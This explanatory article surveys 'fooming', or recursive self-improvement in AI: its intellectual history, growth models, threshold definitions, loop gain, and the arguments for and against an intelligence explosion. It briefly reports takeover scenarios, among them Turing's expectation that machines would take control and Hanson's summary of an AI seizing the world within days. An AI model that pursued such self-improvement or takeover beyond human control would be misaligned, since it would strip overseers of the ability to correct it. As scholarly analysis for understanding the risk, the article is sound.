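# Fooming: rapid recursive self-improvement in AI after a threshold

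## What fooming means and where the idea comes from

Fooming is an informal name for a runaway process in which an AI system becomes good enough at AI research to improve itself or build a better successor. The better system then does the next round of research faster, and so on. Proponents claim that past some threshold, the rounds come so quickly that AI abilities far exceed human ones within a couple of years at most, and perhaps within days. Nobody has observed such a process. The case for it rests on reasoning about feedback loops, growth models from economics and, more recently, measurements of how much AI already helps the people who build it.

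At the end of 2026, the self-improvement loop exists only in part. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that AI systems now write most of the code inside the companies that build them. The 22 authors come from universities, policy institutes and AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. They judge that the resulting productivity gains are still too small to set off a runaway process, but that the newest systems are probably getting close.

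Schlak (2026), in *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?*, a July article in the German magazine Der Spiegel, reported that no AI could yet create a complete, improved copy of itself, though AI could improve small parts of its own software, such as the code that controls how quickly a model trains. Zitong Yang, who wrote his doctoral thesis at Stanford on self-improving AI, told Schlak that humans still decide which piece of code the AI should work on, and that AI is poor at judging its own results. A system that cannot tell good changes from bad ones may stop improving after the first round. Jeff Clune, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, is more hopeful and gave self-improving AI about a 10 per cent chance within two years and 50 per cent within five. Clune co-founded a company that has raised more than 650 million dollars to build it, and he is one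 of Chan's co-authors.

### Building and running a language model

These systems are mostly large language models, programs that produce text and computer code. Each model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, and training is the search for good values for them. The developer's computers give the model a stretch of text, have it predict the next word fragment, measure the error, and adjust every weight slightly to reduce that error, repeating the process an enormous number of times. In a later stage, the model attempts mathematics or programming problems, a checker marks each attempt, and the computers adjust the weights to make successful attempts more likely. This stage has become more important partly because, according to Chan and colleagues, the supply of internet text will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the present rate of progress. One training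 run can take three months or more.

AI developers use computing power, or compute, for experiments and for running finished models as well as for training. Before committing to a long training run, researchers test ideas on many smaller models, such as a new network structure, data mix, or rule for adjusting the weights. Most of these ideas fail, and testing them takes experimental compute. Running the finished model to answer users takes inference compute. A developer has one stock of chips for all of this, so chip time spent on experiments is not available for training or for serving customers.

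Inference matters to fooming because a developer can run many copies of a finished model at once. If the model can do research, inference compute becomes research labour. Chan and colleagues estimate that, if AI reached expert level in AI research at running costs like today's, the chips of a single leading developer could sustain a workforce equal to at least millions of top human researchers. Leading companies now employ thousands. The estimate depends heavily on AI reaching expert level, and today's systems still fail at some tasks that experienced researchers can do.

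Models get better for two broad reasons, more compute (more or better chips) and better algorithms (methods that get more ability out of the same chips). The usual measure of algorithmic progress is algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when a new method matches the ability of last year's model with half the training compute. A developer can use that gain to train a more able model. Related improvements let finished models run on less compute, so the same chips can run more copies.

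Chan and colleagues expect that a runaway process, if one comes soon, will come from software advances, by which they mean better algorithms, data, code and research management. They expect this because software has a shorter feedback loop. A company can put an improved model to work on its own research almost immediately, while better hardware requires factories and data centres that take years to build. Better chips have long run the tools engineers use to design the next chips, but Chan and colleagues argue that AI differs in how much of the work the machine does. A chip-design tool leaves most of the job to engineers, whereas an AI that takes over a growing share of research speeds up a growing share of its own improvement.

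### Kinds of growth

How fast recursive self-improvement could run depends on how the speed of improvement changes as the system improves. If the speed stays the same, growth is linear. If the speed rises in proportion to the system's level, growth is exponential, as with money at compound interest. If doubling the level more than doubles the speed, growth is faster than exponential.

| Year | Linear: adds 1 a year | Exponential: doubles every year | Double exponential: twice as many doublings each year as the year before | Hyperbolic: each doubling takes half as long as the last |
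|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 8 | 1.67 |
| 3 | 4 | 8 | 128 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 5 | 16 | 32,768 | 5 |
| 5 | 6 | 32 | about 2.1 billion | no finite value |

The hyperbolic column looks the least impressive for four years. Its first doubling takes two and a half years, and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before. These intervals add up to exactly five years, so an unlimited number of doublings fits in before the fifth year ends. Five weeks before that date the value is about 50, and four days before it about 500. The double exponential reaches enormous numbers too, but it has a finite value at every date. Its doublings also get shorter (a year, then seven months, then five), but they shrink so gradually that their total length has no limit.

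Forethought, a research organisation that studies the consequences of advanced AI, emphasises this difference in its paper *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). An AI could improve faster than exponentially without its growth becoming infinite in a finite time. The usual models of self-improving AI, which come from economics, can suggest otherwise because the form of equation they use allows only one kind of faster-than-exponential growth, the hyperbolic kind, which does become infinite in a finite time.

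No real quantity follows any of these curves forever. Exponential growth in nature usually turns out to be the early part of an S-shaped curve that flattens when some necessary input runs short, and Forethought expects steeper kinds of growth to flatten too. A hyperbola may still describe a long stretch of the growth better than the alternatives. Chan and colleagues describe AI progress over the last few years as rapid but largely steady, and fooming would be a break from that pattern.

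### From Turing to "foom"

The worry is about as old as the computer. In a 1951 talk, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, the mathematician Alan Turing said that once machines began to think, they would probably soon outstrip human powers, and that we should expect them to take control at some stage. He imagined machines that did not die and sharpened their wits by talking to each other. I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, contributed the idea that they would design better machines.

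Nearly every later writer, including Forethought, starts from a passage Good wrote in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, such a machine "could design even better machines". He concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion,'" and that "the intelligence of man would be left far behind". The first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. The passage is only a few sentences long, and Good doesn't specify how fast this would happen or by what mechanism. Later writers have scrutinized the argument premise by premise, and "unquestionably" has become its most disputed word.

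Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, brought the idea to a wider audience in 1993 with his essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*. He built on Good's work and said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. By "singularity" he meant a point past which existing ways of predicting the future would stop working. This has little to do with the vertical line of the hyperbola, but people have confused the two ever since because both are called a singularity.

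In 2001 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, described what he called a seed AI, a system that can understand and change its own design and that grows the rest of its intelligence by doing so. Good's machine already surpasses every human when the explosion begins, but a seed AI only needs to be good at improving itself. Forethought credits the same 2001 work with the phrase "recursive self-improvement".

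The word "foom" is associated with a 2008 debate between Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts as a book. On 18 November 2008 Hanson summarized their positions. They agreed that machine intelligence would more likely than not appear within a century, and that it deserved thought now. They disagreed most about the chance that a single hand-coded system would go suddenly, without warning, from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance below 1 per cent and believed Yudkowsky put it above 10 per cent.

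Yudkowsky argued that in earlier kinds of progress, the part doing the improving stayed largely the same. Natural selection built very complex animals, but its products rarely changed how selection itself worked, as the invention of sex did. Humans built science and technology, but always with the same brain. He called this fixed part a protected level, and an AI able to redesign itself would have none. He compared the effect to a labourer pushing a wheelbarrow. At constant speed, the distance covered rises in a straight line over time, but if the speed is proportional to the distance already covered, the distance rises exponentially. Human progress was already accelerating with its protected level in place, so he expected removing that level to produce even steeper growth. He admitted that this was reasoning by analogy and good only for qualitative predictions. Hanson, who drew on the economics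 of innovation, thought that progress came from very many small advances by many people, which would make a sudden leap by one system unlikely.

Hanson then tried to summarize Yudkowsky's case in a post titled "AI Go Foom". In his summary, a machine can rewrite its whole source code, while people mostly change themselves only by thinking new thoughts. The machine therefore improves faster as it gets smarter, and one computer might go from less than human intelligence to enough to take over the world in a few days. Yudkowsky replied in the comments with his own version, in which the AI's growth curve is "either flat (below a certain threshold) or FOOM (above that threshold)".

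That post, by the sceptic Hanson, contains the earliest use of the word in the collected debate. The book dates it 10 November 2008, which cannot be right because the post opens by quoting what Hanson had written on the 18th. It is less certain that he coined the word. Yudkowsky took it up at once, in capitals and without asking what it meant, so the two may already have been using it in conversation. LessWrong, an online forum that grew out of the same circle, has a wiki entry called *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. On its discussion page, a visitor asked in 2011 what the letters stood for and was told that they stand for nothing, because "foom" is a sound effect, like "boom" or "whoosh".

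### Four terms that overlap

Writers often use "foom", "recursive self-improvement", "intelligence explosion" and "singularity" interchangeably. Distinguishing the four terms clarifies most disputes about whether fooming is possible or has already started.

Recursive self-improvement, or RSI, is the broadest of these terms. It means that AI systems help build better AI systems, which then do that work better, at whatever speed. Forethought includes cases where humans still do nearly all the work, and cases where the gains soon fizzle out. By that standard RSI has already begun, and Forethought's examples go back to 2016, when researchers used AI to find better methods for training neural networks. Yang, in the interview with Schlak, uses a much stricter standard. He does not count today's AI-assisted programming as genuine RSI, because people still choose the goals and check the results.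 He and Forethought differ over what counts as RSI, not over what AI can do.

Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that packs years of progress into months or less. Good's original version began with a single ultraintelligent machine, but the modern definition does not require one. AI used in many companies could speed up the whole industry without any one system getting far ahead of the rest.

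In fooming, the AI's own work on itself or its successors drives the growth, which is very rapid once it takes hold. Accounts differ on how rapid it is and on how small a scale it happens. Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, describes the scenario of a decade or two ago as a small team whose system goes from unimpressive to superintelligent in days, weeks or perhaps months, on very little compute. Yudkowsky (2008) allowed for a slower foom, writing in *What I Think, If Not Why* that his argument would still hold if it took two years. LessWrong's *AI Takeoff* uses the word more loosely, treating "AI FOOM" as a casual name for any takeoff from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it, which could take decades.

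A finite-time singularity is a property of an equation, the one in the table's last column, and it also appears in models of things other than AI. Forethought cites the economist Michael Kremer, who found in 1993 that over the past million years the human population's annual percentage growth rate had been roughly proportional to its size. A population twice as large grew at about twice the percentage rate, which produces a hyperbola, whereas a constant percentage rate produces an exponential. The world's population did not become infinite, and its growth rate has fallen since the 1960s. An AI could foom along a curve with no singularity, such as a double exponential. When a model of AI progress does contain a singularity, its author is very unlikely to mean that abilities will become infinite on that date. The model must stop being accurate by then at the latest.

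## The threshold an AI would have to reach

In Yudkowsky's short version of fooming, the AI's growth curve is flat below "a certain threshold" and explosive above it. He didn't say there what the threshold is, and other writers have defined it in very different ways. Some say the AI must have a particular ability, such as outperforming every human or rewriting its own code. Others look at how much of the research AI does compared with people. Economists who model the process ask whether each improvement leads to enough further improvement to keep it going. An AI company could pass one of these thresholds years before another, so two people can agree on the facts about a company and still disagree about whether fooming has begun.

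### Better than every human, or able to rewrite itself

Good's ultraintelligent machine surpasses every human at every intellectual activity, but an AI would not have to be that capable to improve itself. A system could be bad at negotiating and writing novels and still be an outstanding AI researcher. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) separates narrow abilities, which help to find better algorithms, from broad ones, which matter to the rest of the economy. In its model, only the narrow abilities feed back into AI research. A runaway process could therefore begin in an AI that is still worse than people at many things.

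Good's machine might also not be enough to start an intelligence explosion. Good wrote that one would "unquestionably" follow, but Cunningham and colleagues point out that it might not. Each new algorithm might be harder to find than the last, or the research might run short of something that intelligence cannot replace, such as chips for experiments.

Yudkowsky's seed AI only has to be able to redesign itself, but that ability doesn't guarantee a second round of improvement. An optimising compiler, for instance, turns source code into fast machine code. When a programmer runs one on its own source code, the new copy works faster but does exactly the same job, so running it on that source code again produces an identical program, and the improvement ends after one round. Yampolskiy's *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015) describes recursive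 self-improvement as getting better at getting better, which the compiler never does. Yudkowsky also considered self-modification insufficient, writing in a 2007 chapter that true recursive self-improvement would appear only after the seed AI had achieved general intelligence.

Present-day language models don't fit the seed AI description well. Neither a model nor its developers can tell from the weights how it thinks. In *The Term Recursive Self-Improvement Is Often Used Incorrectly*, Lermen argues that an AI might notice that its working memory is too small for research but would not know how to enlarge it. It would have to use the same methods as human researchers, such as choosing better training data, adjusting settings and seeing whether test scores rise. He expects this to speed up AI development substantially, but with slower feedback than Yudkowsky had in mind. His objection doesn't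 rule out a runaway process without a seed AI, because an AI that improves its successors by trial and error could still make each successor better at trial and error.

### Who does most of the work

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), used the term "crossover" for the point beyond which an AI system's own actions, rather than people's work on it, mainly drive its further improvement. Crossover depends on how work is divided between people and the AI, as well as on the AI itself. It is also hard to measure because research tasks differ. If an AI writes 90 per cent of the code and a person has the idea that makes the code worth writing, it isn't obvious which of them mainly drove the result.

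Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, has proposed a cleaner test, which is to imagine removing either the AI or the people. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026), a collection of definitions from 28 publications, quotes three of her milestones. AI reaches adequacy in a field when it can just barely keep the work going without humans. It reaches parity when removing the AI would slow progress more than removing all the people. It reaches supremacy when removing the people would speed up progress. Parity is close to Bostrom's crossover, but it can in principle be checked because it predicts what would happen instead of assigning credit for progress.

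Other writers put the threshold at the point where AI can do all AI research as well and as cheaply as human researchers. Cost matters because a machine that matched a good researcher at a thousand times the salary would change little. Versions of this threshold differ greatly in how much research labour they imply. In 2025, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson required AI that could substitute for any remote research worker at a leading AI company. The same year, Davidson and Tom Houlden required AI that could replace every such researcher with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, which amounts to 900 researchers for every one replaced. A company could reach the first version well before the second.

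### Loop gain

None of these thresholds guarantees that improvement will continue. That also depends on the loop gain, which is the amount of further improvement that each unit of improvement leads to. The process keeps itself going when the loop gain is 1 and grows when it is higher. Suppose an AI's algorithms improve by one unit, which makes it better at research, and it then finds another 0.9 of a unit. If the loop gain stays at 0.9, the next rounds add 0.81 of a unit, then 0.73, and so on, and the total approaches ten units but never passes it. If the loop gain is 1.1 instead, the total is about 16 units after ten rounds, 1,160 after fifty and 138,000 after a hundred.

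A gain of 0.9 can still speed up AI progress a great deal. If people contribute one new unit in every round, the loop eventually turns it into almost ten units a round, so progress runs nearly ten times as fast as it would with people alone. Progress fades only when people stop contributing. Forethought similarly argues that a tenfold speed-up could be dangerous even if the growth curve kept its shape, because each year would bring a decade of progress.

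Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration self-sustaining if a 1 per cent rise in algorithmic efficiency raises the speed of further improvement by more than 1 per cent, with the number of researchers and the amount of compute held fixed. Below that level, progress in their model continues because the researchers keep working, but the percentage growth rate of efficiency falls.

Gain is a property of the whole loop, not of the AI system alone. Cunningham and colleagues calculate it by multiplying together the strengths of the loop's links. In an invented example, a 1 per cent improvement in algorithmic efficiency makes the AI 0.5 per cent more able, each 1 per cent of ability adds 1.5 per cent to research effort, and each 1 per cent of effort speeds up discovery by 1.2 per cent. The product is 0.9. If the company then buys more chips for experiments, and each 1 per cent of effort now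 speeds up discovery by 1.4 per cent, the product rises to 1.05, which is past the threshold of 1 even though the AI is the same.

For this reason, nobody could find the threshold by testing a model alone. They would also need facts about the company, such as how fast its algorithms are improving, how it divides its research budget between staff, experiments and running AI, and what share of its technical advances the AI produces. Cunningham and colleagues list these as the largest unknowns and ask AI companies to publish them.

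### The comparison with a nuclear chain reaction

The arithmetic of gain comes from nuclear chain reactions. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, some of which split other atoms. Physicists describe a pile of uranium by its multiplication factor, k, the average number of further splittings that each splitting causes. The reaction dies away if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, applied the idea to minds. He thought most human minds were like piles below the critical size, because an idea presented to one of them produces on average less than one idea in reply. He thought a small proportion could produce a whole theory from a single idea, and he asked whether a machine could be made to do the same. In his 2008 debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky used the first working reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in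 1942, as a model for fooming.

The comparison helps in several ways. A subcritical pile with k at 0.9 turns each neutron from an outside source into about ten. The value of k depends on the whole pile, not just the uranium. A small heap of uranium is harmless because too many neutrons escape from its surface, just as a capable AI in a company with few chips might have little effect on its own successors. Fermi's team added the uranium and graphite in layers that were much alike, yet the pile's behaviour changed abruptly.

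Fermi's reactor also shows that crossing the threshold does not guarantee fast growth. Its k reached only 1.0006, and the reaction doubled about every two minutes. A small fraction of neutrons come from fragments that decay later, and at so low a k the reaction could not grow without them. If every neutron had appeared at once, it would have doubled within seconds. The gain determines whether a reaction grows, but its speed also depends on how long each round takes. Forethought calls the length of a round the generation time and stresses that it varies widely in AI research. An AI might redesign the software around a model, such as its instructions and tools, in seconds. Designing a better way to train a model takes months, and developing new chip-making machines takes decades. With a gain of 1.1, each round's improvement doubles about every seven rounds. That is seven weeks if a round lasts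 a week and seventy years if it lasts ten years. Only the fast case would be fooming, although both have crossed the threshold.

Uranium atoms don't get noticeably harder to split during a short run, so a reactor's k stays about the same unless someone moves a control rod. In AI research, the gain changes as the work proceeds, rising as AI improves and falling as the easy ideas run out. Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that a process that feeds back into itself should either level off or explode, because steady growth would need an exact and unlikely balance. That is correct for a fixed gain, but a changing gain could rise above 1 and then fall back, which Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. If training has two equally expensive parts and AI can improve only one of them, making that part free would at most halve the cost.

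A changing gain also makes the threshold hard to predict. Fermi's team measured the pile as it grew and could predict which layer would make it critical. Cunningham and colleagues think that estimating the equivalent gain for AI, and when it might cross 1, is arguably the most important measurement in the field. But they say they have almost no evidence for how strongly research effort responds to AI ability, one of the three numbers they need. Forethought is more doubtful that measurements can settle the question, because a loop that looks weak over one period could become strong later, and one that looks strong could weaken. On that view, a gain above 1 today is evidence for a lasting runaway process but not proof of one.

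### Research that AI could do, and research that it does

Much of the disagreement about thresholds comes from using "recursive self-improvement" for several of them. Forethought and Yang disagree over how much the term covers. METR, a research organisation that measures AI abilities and employs two of the nine economists, found others who use it only for feedback strong enough for faster-than-exponential growth. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic use it only for an AI that develops its successor with no human help. The economists avoid it as a technical term and use narrower ones, which the table paraphrases.

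| Term | What it means | What may still be untrue |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback loop | What a system produces today goes back into it tomorrow | The effect may be tiny; most technologies have such loops |
| Automatability of research | AI can make improvements at least equal to those of human researchers, on its own and at the same cost | People may still do the research |
| Automation of research | AI actually does the research | Progress may still slow down |
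| Self-sustaining acceleration | AI is enough to speed up progress in AI abilities, with no growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute | The acceleration may not last |

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish automation from automatability. An AI might be able to do the work while people continue to do it, because companies are slow to reorganise or because regulators require it. A company could also automate research before AI is as good as its researchers, if it accepted worse results in return for speed. Cunningham and colleagues define "intelligence explosion" more strictly than Chan and colleagues do, as AI abilities becoming infinite in a finite time. A company could easily have a self-sustaining acceleration without an intelligence explosion in this sense.

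Full automation and self-sustaining acceleration can each occur without the other. Full automation with a gain of 0.9 would produce a burst of progress that fades. A self-sustaining acceleration doesn't require full automation, because its definition holds the number of human researchers constant but doesn't require that number to be zero. A thousand researchers whose work speeds up enough with each new model would meet that definition.

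### Emergence

Some writers call reaching the threshold "emergence", a word that has a separate meaning in research on language models. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) calls an ability emergent if small models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the small models' results. In one of its examples, smaller versions of OpenAI's language model GPT-3 scored close to zero on short addition, subtraction and multiplication problems, but the version with 13 billion parameters did much better. Such jumps seemed to support the fear that a dangerous ability could arrive without warning.

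Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of the jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose a five-digit answer earns a point only if every digit is correct. A model that gets each digit right half the time scores 3 per cent. At 80 per cent per digit it scores 33 per cent, and at 95 per cent it scores 77 per cent, so the score can jump even when the skill improves steadily. When they gave the GPT-3 models partial credit for nearly correct answers, the sudden improvement in arithmetic became gradual. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models, more than 92 per cent of the apparently emergent abilities appeared under just two scoring methods, neither of which gave partial credit. Wei and colleagues had already mentioned this possibility.

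Later work found that scoring does not explain all of the sudden jumps in ability. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues (2024) reported that on some tasks, models do no better than guessing until their error in predicting text falls below a certain level, even with gradual scoring. By giving small models extra training on a task, Charlie Snell and colleagues (2024) could sometimes forecast whether the ability would appear in models built with up to four times as much compute. These results suggest that some abilities do appear at a definite point, but that much of the surprise came from looking at the wrong measure.

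Fooming doesn't depend on whether new abilities really appear suddenly. A loop gain can rise smoothly from 0.98 to 1.02 and change the long-run outcome, while a model that suddenly learns to multiply adds little to AI research. The dispute matters more for how much warning people would get. A research project resembles the all-or-nothing arithmetic test, because one undetected mistake can ruin it. An AI that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time would complete about a third of its 20-step projects without a mistake, and at 99 per cent it would complete about four-fifths. Steady progress in reliability could therefore look sudden to a company that counts only finished projects, but its researchers would see the change coming if they also measured how often the AI gets each step right.

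### A company whose AI writes most of its code

The proposed thresholds can be tested against Chan and colleagues' account of today's leading AI companies, where AI writes most of the code but people still choose the research. Good's threshold is clearly unmet because people are still better at choosing. Yudkowsky's is also clearly unmet, because the AI edits the training software without understanding the resulting model. It is unclear whether Bostrom's crossover has been reached, because the AI does most of the work if work is measured by lines of code, but not if it is measured by the importance of decisions.

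Cotra's test gives a clearer result. Without the AI, the company would go back to working as it did a few years ago. Without the people, nobody would pick the next experiment or notice that a result was wrong, and work would probably stop. The AI has therefore reached neither adequacy nor parity. A second company might have an AI that chooses research as well as its staff do, while its managers keep people in charge as a precaution. The two companies would look the same from outside, but the second could automate all its research in a day if its managers decided to.

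The share of code that AI writes is a poor measure of the loop gain in either company. If writing code took half of the researchers' time, an AI that did all of it instantly could at most double their output, and a better coding model would then add nothing. If the AI also shortens debugging and analysis, and each new version shortens them further, the gain could pass 1 while people still choose every project. In a very rough calculation, Cunningham and colleagues put the present loop below the threshold. They estimate that each extra point on a general index of AI ability raises research productivity by about 9 per cent, and that about 15 per cent would be enough to reach the threshold. They think the 9 per cent figure is rising.

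## The argument for an intelligence explosion, premise by premise

A loop that is still below the threshold might cross it next year, or might strengthen for a while and then weaken again. People who expect it to cross, and to keep accelerating afterwards, rely on Good's argument, which later writers have unpacked into separate claims. In outline, it runs:

1. AI will match humans at designing AI.
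2. A better designer makes a better successor.
3. Each gain is large enough to yield the next.
4. Nothing stops the process early.
5. Therefore, AI abilities will soon pass far beyond the human level.

The philosopher David Chalmers formalized the argument in *The Singularity* (2010). He distinguished AI that is at least as intelligent as an average human, AI that is more intelligent than any human, and superintelligence, which is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He allowed centuries for human-level AI to arrive and decades for each of the two later steps. His conclusion also holds only "absent defeaters", meaning disasters, a lack of interest, or deliberate prevention. Superintelligence arriving fifty years after human-level AI would fit his conclusion but would be too slow to count as fooming. Yudkowsky and Bostrom made stronger claims about speed.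 Yudkowsky drew his main evidence from human evolution, and Bostrom from the history of computing.

### AI will match humans at designing AI

Chalmers argues that because evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, engineers who can plan ahead should be able to produce it too, and faster. Some philosophers object that a machine imitating a human mind would lack real understanding. Chalmers sets this aside by considering only behaviour, since an AI that designed excellent successors without understanding anything would still start the loop of self-improvement. In 2010 he wrote that human-level AI within thirty years would surprise him, though he thought it more likely than not before 2100.

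François Chollet, who created the machine-learning software Keras, denied that there is any general intelligence for AI to match. In his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, he argued that every known intelligent system is specialised, an octopus in being an octopus and a human in being human. He cited the "no free lunch" theorem, by which no problem-solving method beats random guessing on average across all possible problems. Yudkowsky answered the essay passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where he works.

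Yudkowsky answers that the theorem averages over worlds without any regularities, and we don't live in one. He uses the example of predicting coin tosses. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance of another head as (M + 1)/(M + N + 2), where M is the number of heads so far and N the number of tails. After 150 heads and 75 tails, that is about two-thirds. The rule can learn any bias, so it is more general than a rule that always predicts 73 per cent. A person who can notice that a coin strictly alternates is more general still. Generality comes in degrees, and the theorem does not imply that humans have the most of it. Even if Chollet's objection were correct, it would do little to weaken the argument, because designing AI is a specialised task.

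Chollet has a stronger argument when he says that no individual designs an AI. Civilisation does it, with books, computers and thousands of specialists, so he expects no single AI to build one greater than itself. Yudkowsky replies that human players of the board game Go learn from a vast store of recorded games and from earlier masters, yet the program AlphaGo Zero far surpassed them after three days of playing against itself. But Go is a favourable case, because its rules are fixed, every game ends with a clear winner, and a program can play millions of games quickly, whereas testing a new training method takes time and chips. Still, Chollet's lone mind doesn't resemble today's AI, which learns from much of what civilisation has written and can work as many copies at once. His argument may mean that AI will take longer to match a whole research community, but it gives no reason to think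 AI never will. This premise is also the easiest to test, because researchers can give people and AI the same research tasks and compare the results.

### A better designer makes a better successor

Building human-level AI might not lead to more intelligent AI. People can already make a human-level intelligence by having a child, and getting better at having children doesn't produce geniuses. Chalmers therefore asks whether the method that produces human-level AI will be extendible, meaning that its users can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Copying a human brain into a computer may not be extendible, because a more exact copy is no more intelligent than the original. Machine learning is extendible, because a developer can improve the learning algorithm or continue the training. Today's leading systems come from machine learning, so this worry is less pressing than it was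 in 2010.

The premise would also fail if humans were already close to the highest possible intelligence. Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had reached the limit so recently. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) adds that most people can't multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads, which suggests plenty of room for improvement.

A subtler objection is that intelligence and skill at design are different things. Chalmers compared Turing with an average human to show how much a little extra ability can matter. He called the difference between them relatively small, but Turing designed a computer and the average human designed nothing of importance. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad (2024) replies that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing intelligent machines.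 Chalmers had allowed for this by letting any ability, such as programming, replace intelligence in the argument, as long as more of it brings at least proportionally more ability to create systems that have it. Thorstad answers that the example then fails because it isn't clear that Turing's machines could design anything, and because Turing's lead over the average person at design was arguably very large.

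The premise doesn't depend on Turing, though Thorstad is right about him. AI companies can train their models specifically for research work, so it is enough if a model better at AI research builds a better successor. A company could test this by giving several generations of models the same development task.

Chollet thinks human brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI, so he would expect little from better designers in any case. Yudkowsky asks him to imagine AI researchers whose brains run a thousand times faster but who work on ordinary computers. Yudkowsky guesses that progress might speed up by a factor of 50 rather than 1,000, because they would have to choose smaller experiments that finish sooner. He also guesses that giving today's researchers computers a thousand times faster would speed up progress at most fivefold. Nobody has measured either number, but for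 Chollet to be right, faster brains would have to speed up progress by a factor close to 1, which is hard to believe.

*The intelligence explosion revisited* (Jebari and Lundborg, 2018) distinguishes intelligence, which belongs to an individual, from "techne", a more general ability to solve problems using things like tools. Human brains have changed little since the Stone Age, but human techne has grown enormously. If that growth came mostly from better tools, a more intelligent mind might add less than Good assumed. A computer program's mind is harder to separate from its tools, however, because an AI that writes better training software improves the tools that produce its successor's mind.

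### Each gain is large enough to yield the next

Chalmers calls this the proportionality thesis and considers it the most crucial assumption in the argument. Under this thesis, an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems, which amounts to a loop gain of at least 1. If each system is 10 per cent more intelligent than its designer, intelligence passes a hundred times its starting level after 49 rounds. Chalmers also describes how the thesis might fail, with a gain of 10 per cent leading to one of 5 per cent, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. Intelligence would then never rise more than about 21 per cent above its starting level.

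These results depend on the scale. Suppose four successive systems score 100, 110, 121 and 133, each about 10 percent above the last. On a logarithmic scale, their scores rise by equal steps, so each gain is a smaller percentage of the previous score. Chalmers admits that if the argument works on one scale, there is almost certainly another on which it fails, and he restricts it to scales that fit our intuitions about intelligence. When he later replied to 26 commentaries on his paper, he was mildly disappointed that none had concentrated on the proportionality thesis.

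Yudkowsky asked what return a mind gets when it invests its abilities in improving itself. He described three possible outcomes. In a "fizzle", each equal gain in performance takes exponentially more computing power, so millions of copies of the mathematician John von Neumann would achieve only slightly more than one copy. In a "combustion", the returns are just high enough for steady exponential growth, as in the world economy. In an "explosion", the returns are far higher and arrive quickly.

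He thinks an explosion is likely, largely because of how human intelligence evolved. By his rough dates, our ancestors took 3.2 million years to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, and another 1.8 million to reach modern humans. If improvement had been getting ten times harder at each stage, the second period should have been much longer than the first, unless it brought far less mental progress, and he sees no sign that it did.

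Yudkowsky's second piece of evidence is brain size. The human brain uses about 20 per cent of the body's energy and is around four times the size of a chimpanzee's. If extra thinking were worth little, a mutation that let the brain do the same thinking with less energy would lead natural selection to shrink the brain and use the saved energy elsewhere in the body. Instead, brains grew over millions of years. He infers that better brain design made additional brain tissue more worthwhile, in the same way that cheaper lighting can lead people to spend more on light.

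He also uses a standard result from genetics. A mutation that raises its carrier's average number of offspring by a fraction s has about a 2s chance of spreading through the whole population, which takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations in a population of N. With 100,000 individuals, a mutation with a 1 per cent advantage has a 2 per cent chance of spreading and takes about 2,300 generations to do so, while one with a 0.1 per cent advantage has a 0.2 per cent chance and takes about 23,000. Only a few hundred thousand generations separate humans from the ancestor they share with chimpanzees. If each improvement to the brain had brought a much smaller advantage than the last, brain evolution would have almost stopped.

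Yudkowsky then applies his point from the 2008 debate that an AI, unlike natural selection, would become a better designer as it improved. Since natural selection raised intelligence at a steady or slightly increasing rate, he expects an AI on a similar curve either to stall at a low level or to improve faster and faster.

Evolution gives better evidence against a steep fall in returns between apes and humans than about returns beyond humans. The evidence also measures benefits in offspring, and, as Yudkowsky notes, a small mental advantage could have brought many offspring for reasons that wouldn't help an AI, such as competition for mates. He considers whether humans are so far ahead of chimpanzees mainly because language lets knowledge accumulate, which would be a one-time gain. He replies that this gain may be far from complete, because AIs could copy whole skills from one another, while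 people have to teach each other. The argument also assumes that engineering gets harder no faster than evolution did, which fossils can't establish.

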